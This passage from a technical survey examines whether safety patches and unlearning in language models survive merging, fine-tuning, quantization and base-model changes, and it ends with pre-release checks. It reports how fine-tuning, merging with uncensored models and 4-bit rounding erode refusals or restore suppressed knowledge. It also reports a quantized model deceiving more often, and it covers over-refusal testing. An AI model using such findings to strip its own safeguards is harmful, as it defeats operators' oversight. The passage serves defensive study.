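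The researchers also tested two repairs that are closer to a safety patch than the math adapter is. Both take a merged model and remove the weight changes associated with the loss of refusals, one by projection and the other by discarding whole layers. When Qwen was merged with the uncensored model, both repairs lowered the attack success rate on fixed prompts from 46% to about 18%, slightly below the original model's rate. Under the disguise attack, the repaired models still failed about 75% of the time, as the original did, because the repairs removed only the weakness the merge had added and not the base model's own.

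Inspecting the weights before merging isn't a reliable safeguard either. One common method of removing refusals changes particular directions in the weights, and the researchers measured how much of each model's task vector lay along those directions. The share was 99% for the uncensored model made by that method and about 0.1% for adapters trained on math, code, medicine, finance and law. But it was also about 0.1% for an uncensored model made by fine-tuning, which complied with 63% of harmful requests. Merging that model into Qwen raised attack success from 20% to 47%, and projection lowered it only to 45%.

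### After further fine-tuning

A little fine-tuning can remove refusals because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply. The experiment tested the model's original safety training, not a patch, but there is no obvious reason why a patch that works the same way would last longer.

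In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, the largest study of whether weight edits survive, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, and then checked the facts again. They tested 254 configurations. The table shows the share of 100 edits that worked before and after training on commonsense questions. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are two methods for computing the edits.

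| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Full fine-tuning removed most edits in Llama 2 but hardly any in GPT-J, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another. Whether edits survive also depends on how many there are. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, LoRA training lowered the success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%.

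AlphaEdit's edits were generally the more fragile under LoRA. The method writes them into directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, to avoid damaging that knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can freely overwrite these directions because doing so doesn't increase the training error. If they are right, behavior patches face a trade-off between limiting side effects and surviving later training. Mou and colleagues credit their safety adapter's mild side effects to its use of directions that the original model hardly uses, which could also make the adapter easy to erase. Nobody seems to have tested this.

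Freezing the edited layers doesn't stop fine-tuning from weakening the edits. Cheng and colleagues found that edits decayed more when they fine-tuned only the other layers than when they fine-tuned the whole model. An edit depends on the activations it receives and on how later layers use its output, and training the other layers changes both.

Safety edits can fade in the same way. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), researchers edited an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to avoid unsafe images such as nudity, then fine-tuned it to draw in the style of the Naruto cartoons. The edit visibly weakened as the new style emerged, although the paper illustrates this with only one prompt.

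Unlearned material can also return, sometimes after training on harmless data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which starts by splitting a model's possible answers into those that reveal the unwanted knowledge and those that don't. If S is the total probability of the second group, then

p(answer) = S × p(answer, if it reveals nothing) + (1 − S) × p(answer, if it reveals the knowledge)

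Unlearning may raise S close to 1 without changing the last factor. The model then rarely reveals the knowledge, but when it does, its answers are the same as before. Later training that lowers S even slightly brings back complete, accurate answers. The theory covers only knowledge the model gained in fine-tuning.

Teaching a model to refuse is the clearest case of raising S. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares two ways of suppressing facts about TOFU's fictional authors, then trains the models on sentences with a similar structure. Models trained to refuse or say "I don't know" recovered the facts almost completely within a few steps. Models treated with unlearning methods such as gradient ascent recovered less. Refusal training had suppressed the facts faster, so a test right after patching would have made the less durable method look better.

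None of these experiments tested a subtracted task vector or a safety adapter. An operator can often avoid the problem by applying the patch after the customer's fine-tuning, which is how TRACE works. That isn't possible when customers download the weights and train them on their own computers.

### After quantization

Operators often quantize a finished model to 4 or 8 bits per weight. This differs from merging a patch into weights that are already quantized, where every weight starts exactly on the grid of allowed values. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, give the distance between neighboring values as

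s = max|W| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and max|W| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. If the largest weight is 0.08, the step s is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits.

Suppose a patch adds 0.002 to every weight in this group. At 4 bits, a weight of 0.031 rounds to 0.03 with or without the patch, so the change disappears. A weight of 0.034 also rounds to 0.03, but adding the patch gives 0.036, which rounds to 0.04, so the change becomes five times as large. If the original weights are spread evenly between grid values, the patch will move about one in five up to the next grid value, so the average change is still 0.002.

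Quantization therefore affects a patch roughly as DARE does when it drops 80% of the entries and multiplies the rest by five. The noise grows as the patch gets smaller. If the patch changes each weight by only 1% of a step, about one change in a hundred survives, at a hundred times its original size. Eight-bit steps are 16 times finer, so they are much safer for small patches.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning is unusually sensitive to such noise. The unlearned weights sit in a narrow region where forgetting works, and rounding can push them out of it. The researchers made Llama-2-7B forget a set of BBC news articles, then quantized the model. The table shows one of their methods, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the articles it should remember.

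| Version of the unlearned model | Copying forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| 4-bit, trained to withstand rounding | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

The scores measure overlap with the correct text. Quantization nearly doubled the model's score on the articles it should have forgotten and doubled its score on the retained articles, so rounding seems to have undone both the benefit and the damage of unlearning. The last row shows the researchers' partial remedy, which simulates rounding of the most sensitive weights during training and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

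Wang and colleagues report that unlearned models kept 13% of the original model's knowledge on average, and 54% after 4-bit quantization. Those figures appear to measure copying by models unlearned with the four methods that also protect retained knowledge. The same models' average score on questions about the forgotten articles rose less after quantization, from 35 to 52.

Abitante and colleagues used the same model and articles but didn't see the forgotten material return. With the method in the table, the model's copying score fell from 49.0 to 43.4 at 4 bits, and its score for questions on forgotten articles fell from 63.1 to 53.2. The original model scored 63.7 on those questions, so the full-precision model had hardly forgotten anything. Quantization therefore had little to restore and mostly made the model worse at everything.

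One proposal is to unlearn with a LoRA adapter, which tolerates a higher learning rate and so makes larger changes that survive rounding. In the best case, the model with the adapter scored zero both for copying the Harry Potter books and for answering questions about them. At 4 bits, these scores were 0.14 and zero. The score on related material that the model should keep fell from 62.2 to 50.3. But not every LoRA adapter makes large enough changes to survive rounding. Sandha and colleagues' adapter for Nemotron made such small changes that even 16-bit rounding removed most of them.

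Evidence on refusals is more mixed. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) quantized Qwen3-4B in three ways and tested each version on 300 prompts per benchmark.

| Qwen3-4B | Complies with unsafe requests | Deceives when prompted | Follows clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 80.3% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% |
| 4-bit, simple rounding | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% |

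AWQ is a quantization method designed to protect the most important weights. Compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly with AWQ and rose with simple 4-bit rounding, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The 11-point rise in deception is more convincing. A control task based on clear instructions would not have revealed it, because the score on that task fell by only one point.

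In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit quantization raised compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. It also raised the share of repetitive, incoherent replies from 3% to 42%, so some of the apparent compliance was probably gibberish. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can weaken or strengthen refusals, so over-refusal is also worth measuring again.

Another approach is to patch the model after quantizing it. *Q-resafe* (2025) uses the original model to produce safety examples, then adjusts only the quantized model's most safety-critical weights. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this requires additional curated data and gives up some of quantization's efficiency. It proposes including safety in the quantization procedure instead.

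### When a new base model arrives

If a vendor's next model has the same architecture but comes from a separate training run, a stored patch will have the right shape for the new weights but may change the wrong units.

Suppose a small network has two inputs and two hidden units, and its output is a weighted sum of the units. In model A, the first unit takes the first input and the second unit takes the second. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, with their output weights swapped to match, so the two models always produce the same output. A patch for model A subtracts 2 from the first unit's output weight to weaken the response to the first input.

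| Model | Output weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| A, patched | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| B, same patch | (−1, 3) | 3 | −1 |
| B, reordered patch | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Applying the patch unchanged to model B fails to produce the intended change and damages the response to the second input. Reordering the patch's entries to match B's units fixes both problems.

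In a real network, nobody knows the right order in advance. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, estimate it from the two sets of weights, without data or training. Attention layers are difficult because their units are grouped into heads, and mixing units from different heads would change what the network computes. The method first pairs heads by comparing their singular values, which stay the same however the units inside are ordered. It then matches the units within each pair and reorders the task vector accordingly. The researchers report that the reordered vectors improved new versions of image and text models on the tasks the vectors were made for.

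Reordering assumes that each unit in the old model has a counterpart in the new one. Separately trained models may distribute functions across their units differently, in which case no reordering will match the units. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead filters the old task vector using the new model's gradients. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) constructs a vector for the new model, even if its layer sizes differ from the old model's.

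Sometimes a new version of a model is close enough to the old one that a patch can simply be added to it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of the base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its chat version and added the difference to the base Llama 3.1 8B. The model's instruction-following score rose from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model. Its score on GSM8K word problems rose from 56.6 to 79.8, compared with 86.5 for the chat model. But on harder math problems it scored only 29.9, compared with 50.3 for the chat model.

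A controlled experiment shows how quickly this can fail. Lin and colleagues took five published checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's initial training, fine-tuned each on the same math data, and added each resulting vector to the other checkpoints. The table shows results for the final checkpoint.

| Vector added to the final checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From the middle of the second training stage | 77.1% |
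| From the end of the first stage | 70.3% |
| From the middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| From early in the first stage | 19.6% |
| Final checkpoint fine-tuned directly | 75.5% |

The nearest vector worked as well as new fine-tuning, while the two oldest destroyed most of the model's ability. All five checkpoints come from one training run, so shuffled units are an unlikely cause. The weights had probably moved so far that the old change no longer had the same effect. A shared ancestor therefore doesn't ensure that a patch will transfer, and Han and Takahashi's success in reusing a safety patch within a model family may not extend to the next generation.

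LoRA adapters have the same problem. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that old adapters did worse on updated base models than on the original base, but still better than no adapter. This may be good enough for a task adapter, but for a safety patch, partial success could be worse than obvious failure because the operator may assume the fix is still working. If the new model has a different number of layers, the adapter may not attach at all. *Heirloom* (2026) considers this case for adapters trained on a user's phone, and proposes that the new model learn from the old personalized one.

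These transfer experiments measured ordinary abilities, not refusals. Before transferring a safety patch, an operator should test the new model without it, because the fault may have disappeared. If the fault remains, recomputing the patch is usually safer than transferring it. Recomputing can take only minutes for patches computed from activations.

### Checks before release

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several adapters may invalidate the safety assumptions under which each was tested, and that an unlearning patch may hide a behavior that returns when someone paraphrases the question. Operators therefore have to run their tests after all merging and quantization, and they should test the unpatched model too. Otherwise, they can't tell a weakness the patch caused from one it failed to fix.

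| Check | What to run | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | New examples of the original fault, including paraphrases | Rounding or a later change has erased the patch |
| Control tasks | General tests, plus questions closely related to the target | The patch has damaged nearby knowledge |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The patch refuses by topic or wording |
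| Prompt formats | The training template, other templates and plain text | The patch works only in the format used to train it, or interferes with another patch outside that format |
| Attacks | Known disguises, then at least one adaptive attack | The patch changes only the opening of the reply, or the base model was already weak |

A test needs many prompts to show that attacks rarely succeed. If all n independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 attempts and 1% for 300. For adaptive attacks, the operator should also record how many steps or attempts the attacker had, since a failed attack may succeed with a longer search.

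The operator has to repeat the checks after fine-tuning, quantization or a change of base model, because each makes the earlier results out of date. A company that releases open weights can't test every customer's version, but it can briefly fine-tune the patched model on a few harmless datasets, quantize it in the common formats, and check whether the fix remains. If the fix disappears, customers are likely to lose it too.
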